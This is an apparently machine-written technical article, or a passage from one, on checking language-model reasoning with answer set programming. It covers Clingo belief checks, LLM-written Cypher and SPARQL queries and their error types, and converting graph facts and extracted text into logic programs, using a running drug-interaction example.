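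The check also misses a false belief if nothing in the program contradicts it. Agents rely on messages to learn about districts they cannot observe, so one may believe that district 4 still has plenty of food because another agent said so two turns ago.

Some of the problems Clingo reports come from the translation into code rather than from the beliefs. Kostka and Chudziak list unsafe variables and circular dependencies alongside logical inconsistency. An unsafe variable is a coding error, often just a wrongly capitalized name. A circular rule can leave a program without an answer set even when the original sentences are compatible, as in the earlier example of the doctor who objects whenever the patient takes ibuprofen. A system should send such faults back to the translation step, because an agent that receives them as criticism of its beliefs may abandon correct ones.

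### The city-supply simulation

In the simulation, three agents deliver food, medicine and security to a city of four districts. District 1 is the supply depot. Each of the others starts with 100 health points and uses 10 units of every resource per turn. It loses 10 points if fewer than 10 units of a resource remain, and 5 points if at least 10 but fewer than 20 remain. An agent can carry only a limited load, and on its turn it either moves to a neighbouring district or unloads supplies. Each agent gets up to seven turns, and the team's score is the average health of the three non-depot districts at the end.

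Kostka and Chudziak ran the simulation several times for every combination of four configurations and five models. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2023 or 2024.

| Configuration | Agents predict one another | Agents write down their own beliefs | Clingo checks those beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | no | no | no |
| Theory of mind only | yes | no | no |
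| Internal beliefs only | no | yes | yes |
| Both | yes | yes | yes |

GPT-4o kept the districts healthy in every configuration, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about as well. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the lowest scores overall but improved with the extra modules. Llama 3.1 8B did best with theory of mind alone and got worse when the researchers added internal beliefs. GPT-4o mini's scores fell between those of GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo and fluctuated across configurations. The researchers give 95% confidence intervals for the median scores but leave formal significance tests to future work.

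They report that the belief module encouraged organized thinking and prevented some logical errors. They blame its limited success partly on the "vagueness of natural language inputs" and suggest that the extra reasoning overloaded the weaker models.

Vague wording could make the check give wrong results. An agent might write that district 3 has enough food but will need a delivery soon. A translation that drops "soon" produces `enough(d3)` and `needs_delivery(d3)`, which conflict if a constraint forbids a district from having both. The agent then has to repair a contradiction it never wrote. Clingo can also miss a real contradiction if the agent calls a stock "low" in one sentence and "fine" in another, and the translation turns these into two unrelated predicates. This explanation is plausible, but Kostka and Chudziak did not count translation errors, so we can only guess how much of the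 trouble they caused.

The experiment cannot show what the solver contributed, because the last two columns of the table are identical. Clingo checked the agents' beliefs whenever they wrote them down. A better score might come from the check or from making the model describe the situation before it acts, and a worse score might come from the longer reply. An agent that failed the check also got another chance to think, which could help even if the solver's explanation were useless. Separating these effects would take at least two more configurations, one where agents write down beliefs that Clingo doesn't check and one where they get a second attempt without Clingo's explanation.

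Other features of the simulation would make a benefit hard to detect. It rejects illegal moves and gives the reason in every configuration, so even agents in the base case get help with mistakes like the impossible trip to district 3. GPT-4o's scores were high from the start, which left little room for improvement. District health is also an indirect measure of consistency, since an agent with consistent beliefs can still deliver medicine to the wrong place. It would have been more informative to count how many contradictions Clingo found, how many were in the agent's original words, and how many the agent repaired within three attempts.

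### A later test with hand-written rules

The same researchers have since tested Clingo without any translation from English. In *Explainable Belief Harmonization under Dynamic Epistemic Partitions* (Kostka and Chudziak, 2026), the agents are sensors that assign probabilities to possible conditions, such as different road surfaces. A sensor that cannot tell two surfaces apart must give them the same probability. If a camera gives two surfaces probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and rain then makes them look alike, the system replaces both numbers with their average, 0.5.

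A Python program handles the arithmetic and passes Clingo a list of surfaces with unequal probabilities. Using about fifteen rules the researchers wrote by hand, Clingo works out which of those inequalities are now forbidden and which distinction the sensor has lost. In 100 random changes to what the sensors could distinguish, Clingo traced all 673 violations to their causes. In a separate test, it caught all 60 faulty descriptions of the sensors' abilities, such as one that left out a surface. An ordinary Python check also caught all 60, and took 0.01 milliseconds per check, compared with 3 milliseconds for Clingo. In favor of Clingo, Kostka and Chudziak argue that the same rules keep working when the sensors change, while the Python version needs separate code for each kind of fault.

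The researchers had already proved that the rules trace every such violation, so the perfect scores mainly confirm that the software matches the proof. The contrast with the city simulation fits their complaint about vague language, because the sensor system receives exact facts and doesn't rely on a language model to interpret words like "soon" or "enough".

A belief checker could also use Clingo's `#external` declaration, as the sensor system does, to switch facts on and off without grounding the rules again. In a run of 50 changes with 20 conditions and 8 to 12 agents, solving again took a median of about 10 milliseconds. The first grounding is still slow because the rules compare every pair of conditions for every agent. With 100 conditions and 15 agents, grounding and solving together took 81 seconds.

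## Turning a question into a graph query

The sensor system receives exact facts from another program. Most checkers would have to fetch theirs from a knowledge graph, with a query that a language model writes. If the query misses a fact, the solver reasons correctly from an incomplete record, and its output doesn't show that anything is missing.

A written query still has an advantage over an answer from the model's memory. *GGC* (2026), a paper on SPARQL queries, points out that people can inspect both the query and the facts it retrieved.

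### How a model writes the query

Cypher works on property graphs, where entities and relations can both carry details such as a name or a start date. SPARQL works on RDF graphs, which record everything as statements with a subject, a relation and an object. The task is much the same in either language. Suppose the question is whether any drug Ana takes interacts with ibuprofen. A typical system goes through five steps:

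1. It reads the schema, a list of the entity types, relations and properties in the graph. Here `TAKES` runs from people to drugs, and `INTERACTS_WITH` runs from one drug to another.
2. It links the names in the question to entities. The graph may list Ana under her full name or a patient number.
3. It chooses the relations and the direction of each.
4. It adds any filters, such as a date range, and specifies what to return.
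5. It runs the query on the database.

The result in Cypher could be:

```
MATCH (:Person {name: 'Ana'})-[:TAKES]->(d:Drug)
      -[:INTERACTS_WITH]->(:Drug {name: 'ibuprofen'})
RETURN d.name
```

Round brackets enclose entities, square brackets enclose relations, and the arrows show which way the relations run. The query returns one row, warfarin, which the system can turn into the facts `takes(ana, warfarin)` and `interacts(warfarin, ibuprofen)`. SPARQL has no arrows, so the order of subject and object gives the direction:

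```
SELECT ?d WHERE {
  :ana :takes ?d .
  ?d :interactsWith :ibuprofen .
}
```

Finding the right relation can be much harder than finding the right entity. In *KG2Cypher*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe a system for private company graphs in Korean. Their entity search put the right entity among its first 20 candidates 95.0% of the time, but their relation search succeeded only 40.6% of the time. They therefore replaced the relation search with a classifier that assigns each question to one of 11 subjects, such as films or companies. The model then receives every relation for that subject.

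### One reversed arrow

The same question could ask whether ibuprofen interacts with anything Ana takes. A model that follows this word order may start the relation at ibuprofen:

```
MATCH (:Person {name: 'Ana'})-[:TAKES]->(d:Drug)
      <-[:INTERACTS_WITH]-(:Drug {name: 'ibuprofen'})
RETURN d.name
```

This query is valid Cypher, and every name in it exists in the graph. But the graph stores the interaction once, as an arrow from warfarin to ibuprofen, and the query matches only an arrow in the opposite direction. It returns no rows and no error message, so neither fact about warfarin is added to the logic program. Clingo cannot derive the contraindication, `may_take(ana, ibuprofen)` appears in the answer set, and the unsafe advice passes the check. Adding the rule `interacts(D, E) :- interacts(E, D).` to the program doesn't help, because the program contains no interaction fact to reverse.

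Pusch, Courtiol and Conrad (2026), in *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering*, give an example of a reversed relation in a query to a graph of mathematical software. The question was which ten authors had created the most packages. The query contained `(a:Author)-[:HAS_AUTHOR]->(s:SoftwarePackage)`, but the relation should run from the package to the author. The model corrected the query after a user pointed out the direction. Eight of 14 models answered this question correctly on the first try, though some of the other six may have failed for reasons other than a reversed relation.

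Cypher matches a relation in either direction when the pattern has no arrowhead, as in `-[:INTERACTS_WITH]-`. That would be the safest choice for Ana, but it can make a count wrong. *CypherGuard* (Chen, Ozsoy and colleagues, 2026) describes a graph that stores diplomatic relations twice, once in each direction, so an undirected query counts each of Germany's partners twice. Duplicate rows are harmless when they become facts in a logic program, because repeating a fact doesn't change the answer sets.

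### Queries that run and queries that are right

The reversed query counts as a success by one common measure, the execution rate, which is the share of queries that run without an error. Execution accuracy is stricter: it is the share of queries that return the same result as the correct query. For n questions, the definition that Chen and colleagues give amounts to

$$\text{execution accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[R(\hat{c}_i)=R(c_i^{\star})\right]$$

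where $\hat{c}_i$ is the model's query for question i, $c_i^{\star}$ is the correct query, and R gives the rows a query returns, including duplicates. The term $\mathbf{1}[\dots]$ is 1 if the two results are equal and 0 if they are not. A query that fails or times out counts as wrong.

The two measures can differ widely. In *Achieving Precise Text-To-Cypher Via Grounded Knowledge Graph Data Generation*, Cazzaro, Lennon and Quattoni (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on four benchmarks that cover 19 graphs. The models received the schema and ran with reasoning switched off. The figures below are averages over the test sets in each benchmark.

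| Benchmark | GPT-5.5: queries that ran | GPT-5.5: score | Claude Opus 4.7: queries that ran | Claude Opus 4.7: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CypherBench | 98.7% | 88.8 | 99.2% | 88.6 |
| MindTheQuery | 98.4% | 87.7 | 97.1% | 87.5 |
| Text2GQL-Bench | 97.0% | 65.3 | 98.3% | 63.3 |
| ZOGRASCOPE | 93.0% | 65.7 | 97.2% | 70.9 |

Across all 21 test sets, 97.4% of GPT-5.5's queries ran, and its average score was 78.5. Claude Opus 4.7's figures were 98.1% and 78.6. Both models are older than the ones Potash tested for coherent probabilities, so the newest models may do better.

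Cazzaro and colleagues call their scores execution accuracy, but the scores are more lenient than the formula. They give partial credit (F1, on a scale of 0 to 100) because some of the benchmarks' own "correct" queries return unrequested columns, so errors in the benchmarks may explain some of the shortfall. Partial credit is too lenient for a safety check, because a query that finds nine of ten interacting drugs scores about 95, even if the missing one is warfarin.

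The gap is wider for smaller models. On the 2,348 test questions of CypherBench, whose graphs come from Wikidata, Chen and colleagues found that 93.5% of GPT-5.4-mini's queries ran but only 63.4% returned the right result, so about four in five of its wrong queries ran without an error. *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs* (Jourlin, 2026) tested Qwen3-Deep, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 200 questions, using software that forces its output into a valid format. All 200 queries were valid Cypher, but only 79.5% gave the right answer (95% confidence interval 74% to 85%). The model had written 180 of the questions itself, so Jourlin treats the score as a measure of internal consistency. The model may well do worse on questions written by others.

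Questions from real users can be harder. Pusch and colleagues collected five questions from biologists who study spotted hyenas and had not seen the graph. GPT-5.2 answered one correctly on the first try and four after up to two corrections from a researcher. On nine questions the researchers wrote themselves about the software graph, it got eight right on the first try. These samples are tiny, but they give some reason not to rely on tidy benchmark questions.

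Some evaluations also test only part of the task. *Text-to-SPARQL Generation with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives its model the correct identifiers for every entity and relation, which removes a major source of error. Its scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a system would perform if it had to find the identifier for "Ana" itself.

Training a small model on the graph it will query can make up for its size. Cazzaro and colleagues automatically generated practice questions from each graph and trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. Its average score rose from 37.9 to 74.3, close to the scores of the two large models. Small models are useful for hospitals, which may not be allowed to send patient data to an outside company. Choi and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 20,700 examples. On 2,621 test questions, 99.9% of its queries ran and its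 F1 score was 96.4 out of 100, although the test questions came from the same automatic process as the training examples.

### How queries go wrong

Most of the errors in these studies fall into five groups, and all of them could affect Ana:

| Error | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Invented identifier | The query uses a made-up patient number | Nothing, or another patient's drugs |
| Plausible but wrong relation | It looks up the drugs Ana is allergic to, not the ones she takes | The wrong drugs, or nothing |
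| Reversed edge | It looks for an arrow from ibuprofen to warfarin | Nothing |
| Misread date or number | It keeps only prescriptions that end after today, but an open-ended prescription has no end date | Warfarin is missing |
| Incomplete graph | Nobody recorded the interaction | Nothing, though the query is correct |

When Choi and colleagues relied on prompts alone, they found invented identifiers, wrong relations and misread values. A model cannot infer a company's internal identifiers from a question. It may also confuse an episode's number with the total number of episodes, or compare a month with a field that holds a different kind of value.

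*SAGA* (2026) sorts 111 wrong answers from SPINACH, another system that writes SPARQL. In 36.9% of them, the query applied a relation to the wrong type of entity, such as using a relation meant for biological species on a person. In another 33.3%, the query linked a name to the wrong entity. In the remaining 29.7%, the entities and relations were right but the query had the wrong structure.

A better query cannot fill gaps in the graph. In a small manual check of failed queries on Wikidata, *Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs* (2026) traced half of the verified errors to missing relations or details. For a question about who published *Writers & Lovers*, the query found the right book, but Wikidata had no publisher for it.

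Syntax errors are only a small share of the mistakes language models make when writing graph queries. Of 240 wrong outputs from Qwen3.5-9B in *PIPE-Cypher* (2026), 52.1% ran but returned the wrong answer, 32.9% failed during execution, 10.4% did not fit the schema, and 4.6% did not parse.

### Checking the query against the database

The simplest safeguard is to have a model review the query, but a model that sees only the query can judge only whether it looks reasonable. In one of Pusch and colleagues' examples, a user asks who wrote "graphclust", which is a software package. The query searches for a publication of that name and returns nothing, yet the model judges the pattern sensible when it reviews the query.

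Pusch and colleagues also planted faults in 75 of 90 queries and asked five models from 2024 and 2025 to find them. The models flagged between 68% and 89% of the faulty queries. They were prompted to look for reversed relations, and two models caught every one. Those queries were about actors and films, where one direction is clearly wrong, whereas a reversed `INTERACTS_WITH` looks natural.

The database itself can settle such questions. Gusarov, Volkova and colleagues, in *VeriCypher*, run each query and let a language model judge whether the result answers the question. If a name looks doubtful, their system extracts the entity types, relations, properties and values from the query and looks them up in the graph and its schema. It then suggests the closest matches, and the model writes a new query, with up to three attempts in all. On the same 2,348 CypherBench questions, the results were:

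| Method | DeepSeek V4 Flash: ran | DeepSeek V4 Flash: exact answer | Qwen3 Coder Next: ran | Qwen3 Coder Next: exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 95.4% | 63.7% | 91.0% | 47.7% |
| With review and retries | 98.0% | 69.3% | 92.6% | 54.2% |
| With name checks as well | 98.7% | 71.9% | 95.8% | 58.0% |

Review and retries accounted for about two thirds of the improvement. Looking up names added 2.6 points for DeepSeek and 3.8 for Qwen, although Qwen's accuracy fell slightly on the geography and basketball graphs.

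CypherGuard improved accuracy more. It guides the first draft with examples and rules, corrects relations that contradict the schema, and then runs the query. With it, GPT-5.4-mini's execution accuracy on CypherBench rose from 63.4% to 88.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 71.8% to 94.7%. Chen and colleagues removed five components from the GPT-5.4-mini version one at a time:

| Component | What it does | Points lost without it |
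|---|---|---|
| Repair loop | Reverses or rewrites a query that fails or returns nothing | 10.8 |
| Solved examples | Show the model three similar questions with correct queries | 6.6 |
| Rule library | Warns the model about 14 common mistakes | 4.4 |
| Value lookup, part of the repair loop | Finds the stored form of a name, such as "United States of America" for "United States" | 2.3 |
| Query outlines | Show the model the general form of common queries | 1.2 |

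They did not measure the schema corrections separately. The gains were much smaller on a second dataset of 1,003 questions over 11 databases, where GPT-5.4-mini rose from 47.4% to 56.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 56.6% to 62.5%.

Ana's reversed query would be hard for CypherGuard to fix. The schema corrections can fix a reversed `HAS_AUTHOR`, which only runs from a work to a person, but `INTERACTS_WITH` joins two drugs, so both directions fit the schema. When the query returns nothing, the repair loop would reverse every arrow at once. That corrects `INTERACTS_WITH` but also reverses `TAKES`, so the query looks for a drug that takes Ana and still returns nothing. The fix then depends on whether the language model corrects the mistake when it rewrites the query.

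One of the schema corrections could even hide an interaction. If a graph stores nearly all relations of some type in both directions, CypherGuard replaces an undirected pattern with a directed one to avoid double counting. It does this for the diplomatic relations, although 4.8% of those edges have no counterpart in the other direction. A directed query can therefore miss a partner whose edge is stored only in the opposite direction, and a missed interaction would matter far more to Ana than a duplicate row.

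Neither system reliably detects a query that returns plausible but wrong rows. According to Chen and colleagues, most of the 270 questions that GPT-5.4-mini still got wrong failed in this way. Gusarov and colleagues report that their remaining errors are concentrated in questions that need "or", grouping, optional conditions or several steps, and they list symmetric relations among the weak points. In the hyena study, a query meant to find fathers that had never left their birth clan only compared each father's birth clan with his current one. It therefore included males that had left and come back, and noticing this error required someone who understood the question.

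An empty result is also an unreliable sign of a faulty query. CypherGuard treats it as one, but for many patients "no interacting drugs" is the correct answer. The loop would then try to repair a correct query, and it accepts a reversed version as soon as that returns something. If Ana has no children, a query for her children could return her parents. We can learn little about this risk from the published scores, because Cazzaro and colleagues removed questions with empty answers from their tests, and Chen and colleagues did the same for their second dataset.

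A checker can avoid some of these problems by retrieving more than the question needs. One query could fetch every drug Ana takes, and another could fetch every interaction that involves ibuprofen, in either direction. The solver would then match the two lists. An empty medication list would be easier to notice, and each query would need only one relation. That should reduce errors, since Choi and colleagues found that the prompted model gpt-oss-120B failed on 19% of queries with one relation and 73% of those with four, even when given the correct entities and relations. Both queries are also simple enough for a programmer to write once by hand, so the model would only have to fill in the names.

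## Turning retrieved facts and text into a logic program

The simplest way to build the program is for people to write the rules and software to supply the facts. Ana's two rules are the same for every patient, so a pharmacist can review them once. An ordinary program can convert facts from the knowledge graph, but a language model has to extract facts from text, such as a doctor's letter or the argument under test.

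### From an edge to a fact

Each edge of a knowledge graph is a triple, which *SymAgent* (2025) writes as (e, r, e′). To convert it, a program turns the relation r into a predicate and the two entities into its arguments, in the direction of the arrow. The `TAKES` edge from Ana to warfarin becomes `takes(ana, warfarin).`

A name like "St John's wort" contains spaces and a capital letter, so it has to go in double quotes or become something like `st_johns_wort`. If the hospital has two patients called Ana, both turn into the constant `ana` and their medication lists merge. It is safer to build constants from the graph's identifiers and keep the readable names in separate facts.

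An edge may also record where a fact came from and when. The program can keep these details as extra arguments:

```
record(ana, warfarin, taking,  hospital, 20260110).
record(ana, warfarin, stopped, doctor,   20261102).

outdated(P, D, T) :- record(P, D, _, _, T), record(P, D, _, _, U), U > T.
takes(P, D) :- record(P, D, taking, _, T), not outdated(P, D, T).
```

The hospital listed warfarin in January, and Ana's doctor noted in November that she had stopped taking it. The January record is outdated, so the program does not derive `takes(ana, warfarin)`. Without the dates, the two records would contradict each other. The rest of Ana's program still uses `takes` with two arguments, so it does not need to change.

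*Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (2025) points out that medical knowledge bases often contain errors, outdated entries and conflicting guidelines. The newest record isn't always the right one, so a rule might rank sources instead of dates. *MedRule-KG* (2025) gives each fact in a small drug graph a credibility weight, so that doubtful facts count for less. In Clingo, the weight could be another argument of the fact, and a rule could ignore facts below a minimum weight. Clingo calculates in whole numbers, so a weight of 0.9 would become 90.

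### Making "Advil" and "ibuprofen" meet

Suppose the model's argument recommends Advil, a brand of ibuprofen. The translation produces `treats(advil, headache)`, while the graph supplies `interacts(warfarin, ibuprofen)`. Clingo handles `advil` and `ibuprofen` as unrelated drugs, so it finds no interaction between `warfarin` and `advil`, and the advice passes the check.

Comparing spellings cannot solve this, because the two names have almost nothing in common. In *Building Trustworthy AI*, Al Machot, Horsch and Ullah (2024) propose a pipeline that matches a model's output to a fixed vocabulary before an answer set solver checks it. The matching methods they list include string similarity, synonym databases and comparison of meaning, but they ran no experiments. Matching drug names by string similarity alone would be dangerous, because hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure, and hydroxyzine,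 an antihistamine, differ in only three letters.

For medicines a synonym table already exists. RxNorm, a vocabulary from the US National Library of Medicine, links branded and generic drugs to their active ingredients. Ibuprofen has the identifier 5640, so a converter can look up both names and use the same constant for each. Some brands contain more than one ingredient. One of the brand names that the National Library of Medicine links to ibuprofen is Advil Sinus Congestion and Pain, which also contains a decongestant. Such a product should keep its own constant, with a rule for its ingredients:

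```
contains(advil_sinus, ibuprofen).
contains(advil_sinus, phenylephrine).
contraindicated(P, B) :- contains(B, D), contraindicated(P, D).
```

The table does not cover every drug name. According to the National Library of Medicine, about 40% of the drug names in RxNorm's source vocabularies receive no standard name because they are out of scope or too ambiguous. If a name has no match, the converter should stop and request clarification, because inventing a new constant would recreate the Advil problem.

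Language models can help with matching, but they are unreliable on their own. *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?* (2025) found that they "over-rely on names" when they identify the ingredients of Chinese drugs. In the pharmacy system described in *Medication counseling with large language models* (2026), the model at first matched customers' words to database terms by itself. This often failed when several entries were similar, such as potato starch and corn starch, so the developers added tools that look up the closest entry. *Knowledge-augmented Agentic AI for Mental Health Medication Information Seeking* (2026) has a model list the brand names of each generic drug. Its prompt mentions illnesses of the nervous system to exclude identical brand names from other fields of medicine.

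Some database entries are implicit rules. For example, the pharmacy system's table included "Asthma (if glucocorticoids)", a phrase no customer would say. A logic program can express this entry as a rule with two conditions, that the person has asthma and that they take a glucocorticoid. Each condition can then match something the customer said.

### Missing edges

Even if every name is correct, missing information means different things in the graph and in the solver. If a graph has no edge between warfarin and ibuprofen, that usually means nobody has recorded an interaction. Under default negation, the solver assumes that no interaction exists, which is the closed-world assumption. Ana's program would therefore approve the ibuprofen, as it did after the reversed query, while the stricter rule with strong negation would reject every drug.

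One remedy is to record what people have checked. The fact `known(warfarin, ibuprofen)` could mean that somebody examined this pair and entered any interaction they found. Similarly, `list_complete(ana)` could mean that somebody confirmed Ana's medication list. These rules replace the old `may_take` rule:

```
candidate(P, D) :- has(P, C), treats(D, C).
unchecked(P, D) :- candidate(P, D), takes(P, E), not known(E, D).
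unchecked(P, D) :- candidate(P, D), not list_complete(P).
may_take(P, D)  :- candidate(P, D), not contraindicated(P, D),
                   not unchecked(P, D).
```

Nobody has checked warfarin with ibuprofen, so the program derives `unchecked(ana, ibuprofen)` and withholds permission. If Ana took only paracetamol, and the graph recorded a check of paracetamol with ibuprofen that found no interaction, she would get permission once her list was confirmed. The second `unchecked` rule covers a missing prescription. Without it, an empty medication list would pass because there would be no pair to check.

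Withholding permission is still ambiguous, since it could mean that ibuprofen is dangerous for Ana or that nobody knows. The second remedy adds a third answer:

```
verdict(P, D, no)  :- candidate(P, D), contraindicated(P, D).
verdict(P, D, yes) :- may_take(P, D).
verdict(P, D, undetermined) :- candidate(P, D),
    not contraindicated(P, D), unchecked(P, D).
```

Ana's verdict is now `undetermined`, and the system can ask a pharmacist or run another query. It should not tell the model that the argument contains a contradiction, because it has found none. One recorded interaction is enough for "no", even if other pairs are unchecked, but "yes" requires checking every pair.

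Recording which drug pairs somebody has examined is extra work for whoever maintains the graph. A thousand drugs form 499,500 pairs, and few databases keep such a record. Marking whole drugs takes less work, since a single fact can record that warfarin's list of interactions is complete. If very little is marked, most verdicts will be "undetermined" and people may start to ignore them.

### LLMASP: the model extracts, people write the rules

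LLMASP, a system from the University of Calabria, applies this division of labour to text. Alviano, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Answer Set Programming and Large Language Models for Enhanced Structured Representation*, describe how it works. Two files in YAML, a plain-text format for settings, control the system. The behavior file holds general prompts that suit any subject, and the application file holds the details of one subject. An application file for Ana's case might look like this:

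```
preprocessing:
- _: The text describes a patient. Write names in lowercase
     and in double quotes.
- has("person", "complaint"): List each person's complaints.
- takes("person", "drug"): List the drugs each person takes now.
knowledge base: |
  contraindicated(P, D) :- takes(P, E), interacts(E, D).
  may_take(P, D) :- has(P, C), treats(D, C),
                    not contraindicated(P, D).
postprocessing:
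- may_take("person", "drug"): Say that "person" may take "drug".
```

The system then works through these steps:

1. It tells the model to act as a translator from ordinary language into facts, and gives it the context from the line marked `_`.
2. It sends one request for each kind of fact, with the text, the instruction and the required format. It keeps the facts in the reply and ignores everything else.
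3. It adds the facts from a database file, which is where the graph's interactions would go, and the fixed rules.
4. Clingo looks for an answer set.
5. The model puts the result into words.

In the paper's example, a customer writes "I want three apples. Also add milk." The model extracts a request for apples, a request for milk and the quantity three. A rule then uses default negation to set the quantity of milk to one, because the customer did not specify one. This default is harmless in a shop, but a missing dose of warfarin should lead to a question instead.

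An earlier report, *Answer Set Programming and Large Language Models interaction with YAML* (Alviano and Grillo, 2024), covers the last step in more detail. The language model receives each group of conclusions with an instruction for wording it, then summarizes the sentences it wrote. This can add claims. In the report's example, the solver concludes that three friends can go out for pizza together, and the model writes that all three enjoy pizza. If no answer set exists, the process ends in failure. A consistency checker would need to do more, since it has to explain this case.

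To test the extraction, Alviano and colleagues took problems from answer set programming competitions, generated descriptions of them from templates, and compared the extracted facts with the originals. The scores are F1, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| General request for facts | 20.1 | 12.8 |
| With a description of the problem | 23.8 | 27.3 |
| With the format of the facts | 69.4 | 84.1 |
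| With both | 73.7 | 90.4 |
| LLMASP, best settings | 80.9 | 98.1 |

Most of the improvement came from stating the format, because a model choosing its own predicates will rarely choose the ones the rules use. LLMASP's separate requests added another seven or eight points. However, the texts came from templates, and a real doctor's letter would be harder to read.

Rules can also do part of the extraction. In Ricochet Robots, a puzzle about robots on a grid, the models often attached a wall to the wrong square. Alviano and colleagues instead asked for a more literal fact, which named both squares and the direction, and used a rule to derive where the wall belonged. With one set of prompts, this raised the 8B model's score on that puzzle from 56 to 95. Some other scores fell slightly, but it generally seems sound to have the model extract only what the text says and to use rules to derive what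 follows.

### Restricting the output with a grammar

A grammar can keep a model's output in a fixed format by blocking any token (a word, piece of a word or symbol) that would break it. In *LLMASP*, Grillo (2025) compared grammars for JSON, which labels every value, and CSV, which lists bare values. JSON was more accurate, with a mean F1 across 16 problems of about 0.88, against 0.82 for CSV, when the prompt left out the problem description. JSON's lead was large on a few problems, such as finding patterns in permutations (0.61 against 0.42), but CSV did better on a couple. CSV needed 22% fewer tokens, so the whole test took 540 seconds instead of 665.

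Grillo did not test the model without a grammar, but *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) compared models with and without one on 100 tasks that required JSON in a specified layout. Every model tested did better with a general JSON grammar than with none, and better still with a grammar for the exact layout.

A grammar ensures that facts have the right form, but they can still be false. Grillo's example allows only the names Alice, Marco and Luca, so if the text is about Sofia, the model has to use one of those names. A grammar that lists every drug in the graph would solve the spelling problem but force the same error when the text mentions a drug that isn't listed, so it should always allow "none of these".

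### Letting the solver decide what to ask

LLMASP makes a separate request for every kind of fact, including facts the text could not contain. *Logic-Guided Data Extraction with Answer Set Programming and Large Language Models* (Alviano, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) uses the solver to skip pointless requests. Each kind of fact can have guards, conditions that must hold before the system asks for it. In Ana's case, a guard could allow a question about doses only after the model has found a drug. After each reply, Clingo adds whatever follows from the new facts, and the system checks the guards for the next request.

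They tested the method on descriptions of graphs and on a mixture of four kinds of logic puzzle. The comparison system asked for everything, either keeping all the replies or filtering them afterwards with hand-written constraints. Guards and filtering gave the same accuracy, so they share columns here:

| Texts | Model | Requests without guards | Requests with guards | F1, unfiltered | F1, filtered or guarded | Texts with every fact right, filtered or guarded |
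|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphs | Llama 3.1 8B | 240 | 203 | 0.800 | 0.893 | 61.7% |
| Graphs | Llama 3.1 70B | 240 | 193 | 0.870 | 0.952 | 85.0% |
| Graphs | GPT-OSS 120B | 240 | 186 | 0.944 | 1.000 | 100% |
| Puzzles | Llama 3.1 8B | 2,998 | 876 | 0.440 | 0.842 | 2.3% |
| Puzzles | Llama 3.1 70B | 3,072 | 864 | 0.572 | 0.963 | 46.9% |
| Puzzles | GPT-OSS 120B | 3,072 | 864 | 0.632 | 0.947 | 55.5% |

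On the puzzles, guards cut the number of requests by about 72%. Much of that reduction probably comes from a single guard, which skips the questions about the other three puzzles once the system has identified which of the four the text describes. On the graph texts, guards cut requests by 15% to 23%, which is a better estimate of the saving when the checker's subject is already known. Guards also made extraction much better than it was with unfiltered replies, but filtering the replies afterwards improved it just as much, so the advantage of guards is that they reduce the number of requests.

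The last column matters most for a consistency check because one missing or false fact can change the verdict. With the 70B model, more than half of the puzzle texts had at least one such error, even though its F1 was 0.963.

Guards can also make the system miss facts. If the model fails to extract Ana's warfarin, the guard fails and the system never queries the model for the dose. Alviano and colleagues prove that their method gives the same result as querying for everything, but only for the case without guards. With guards, getting the same result depends on the model having no true facts to return whenever a guard fails.

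Their system also has a useful way to notice missing facts. One of their texts says that a layer of a graph has three nodes but names only two, and a rule turns the mismatch into a warning. The same idea works for a letter that says Ana takes three medicines:

```
stated(ana, 3).
missing(P, N-M) :- stated(P, N), M = #count { D : takes(P, D) }, M < N.
```

If the program contains only one `takes` fact for Ana, it derives `missing(ana, 2)`, and the system can go back to the text or ask the user.

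### SymbolLKG: rules as part of the graph

The designs described so far keep the rules in a separate file. *SymbolLKG* (Fan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) stores them in the graph itself, as nodes linked to the entities and concepts they apply to. A question about one patient can then retrieve a relevant rule even if the two share no words. Unlike LLMASP, SymbolLKG uses a language model to extract both the rules and the facts from the text.

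To answer a question, SymbolLKG goes through five stages:

1. It finds nodes that match the names in the question or are close to it in meaning.
2. It follows the links from those nodes to nearby rules and constraints.
3. A language model removes the nodes it considers irrelevant.
4. A router, which is another prompt to the model, chooses a solver. Z3 handles arithmetic and ordering, Prover9 handles proofs in first-order logic, and Pyke handles simple if-then rules. Clingo is not among them.
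5. The model writes code for that solver and gets up to three attempts to fix errors.

The system computes each entity's identifier from its simplified name and its type, so "The blue book" and "Blue Book" become one node. Advil and ibuprofen would remain separate, and two mentions of warfarin would too if the model labelled one a drug and the other a medication.

The third stage can remove a rule that matters. In a worked example about office equipment, the model discarded one of the puzzle's conditions. The answer is the same without that condition, but if the model discarded the rule about interactions, Ana's ibuprofen would pass the check.

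Fan and colleagues ran SymbolLKG with Llama 3.3 70B on five reasoning benchmarks. They compared it with chain-of-thought prompting and with Logic-LM, the 2023 system that translates problems for several solvers:

| Benchmark | Chain of thought | Logic-LM | SymbolLKG |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO (first-order logic) | 70.6% | 78.9% | 71.4% |
| AR-LSAT (law school admission puzzles) | 35.1% | 43.0% | 57.9% |
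| LogicalDeduction (ordering puzzles) | 75.3% | 87.6% | 90.8% |
| ProntoQA (chains of simple rules) | 98.8% | 83.2% | 100% |
| ProofWriter (rules and proofs) | 68.1% | 79.7% | 73.6% |
| Average | 69.6% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

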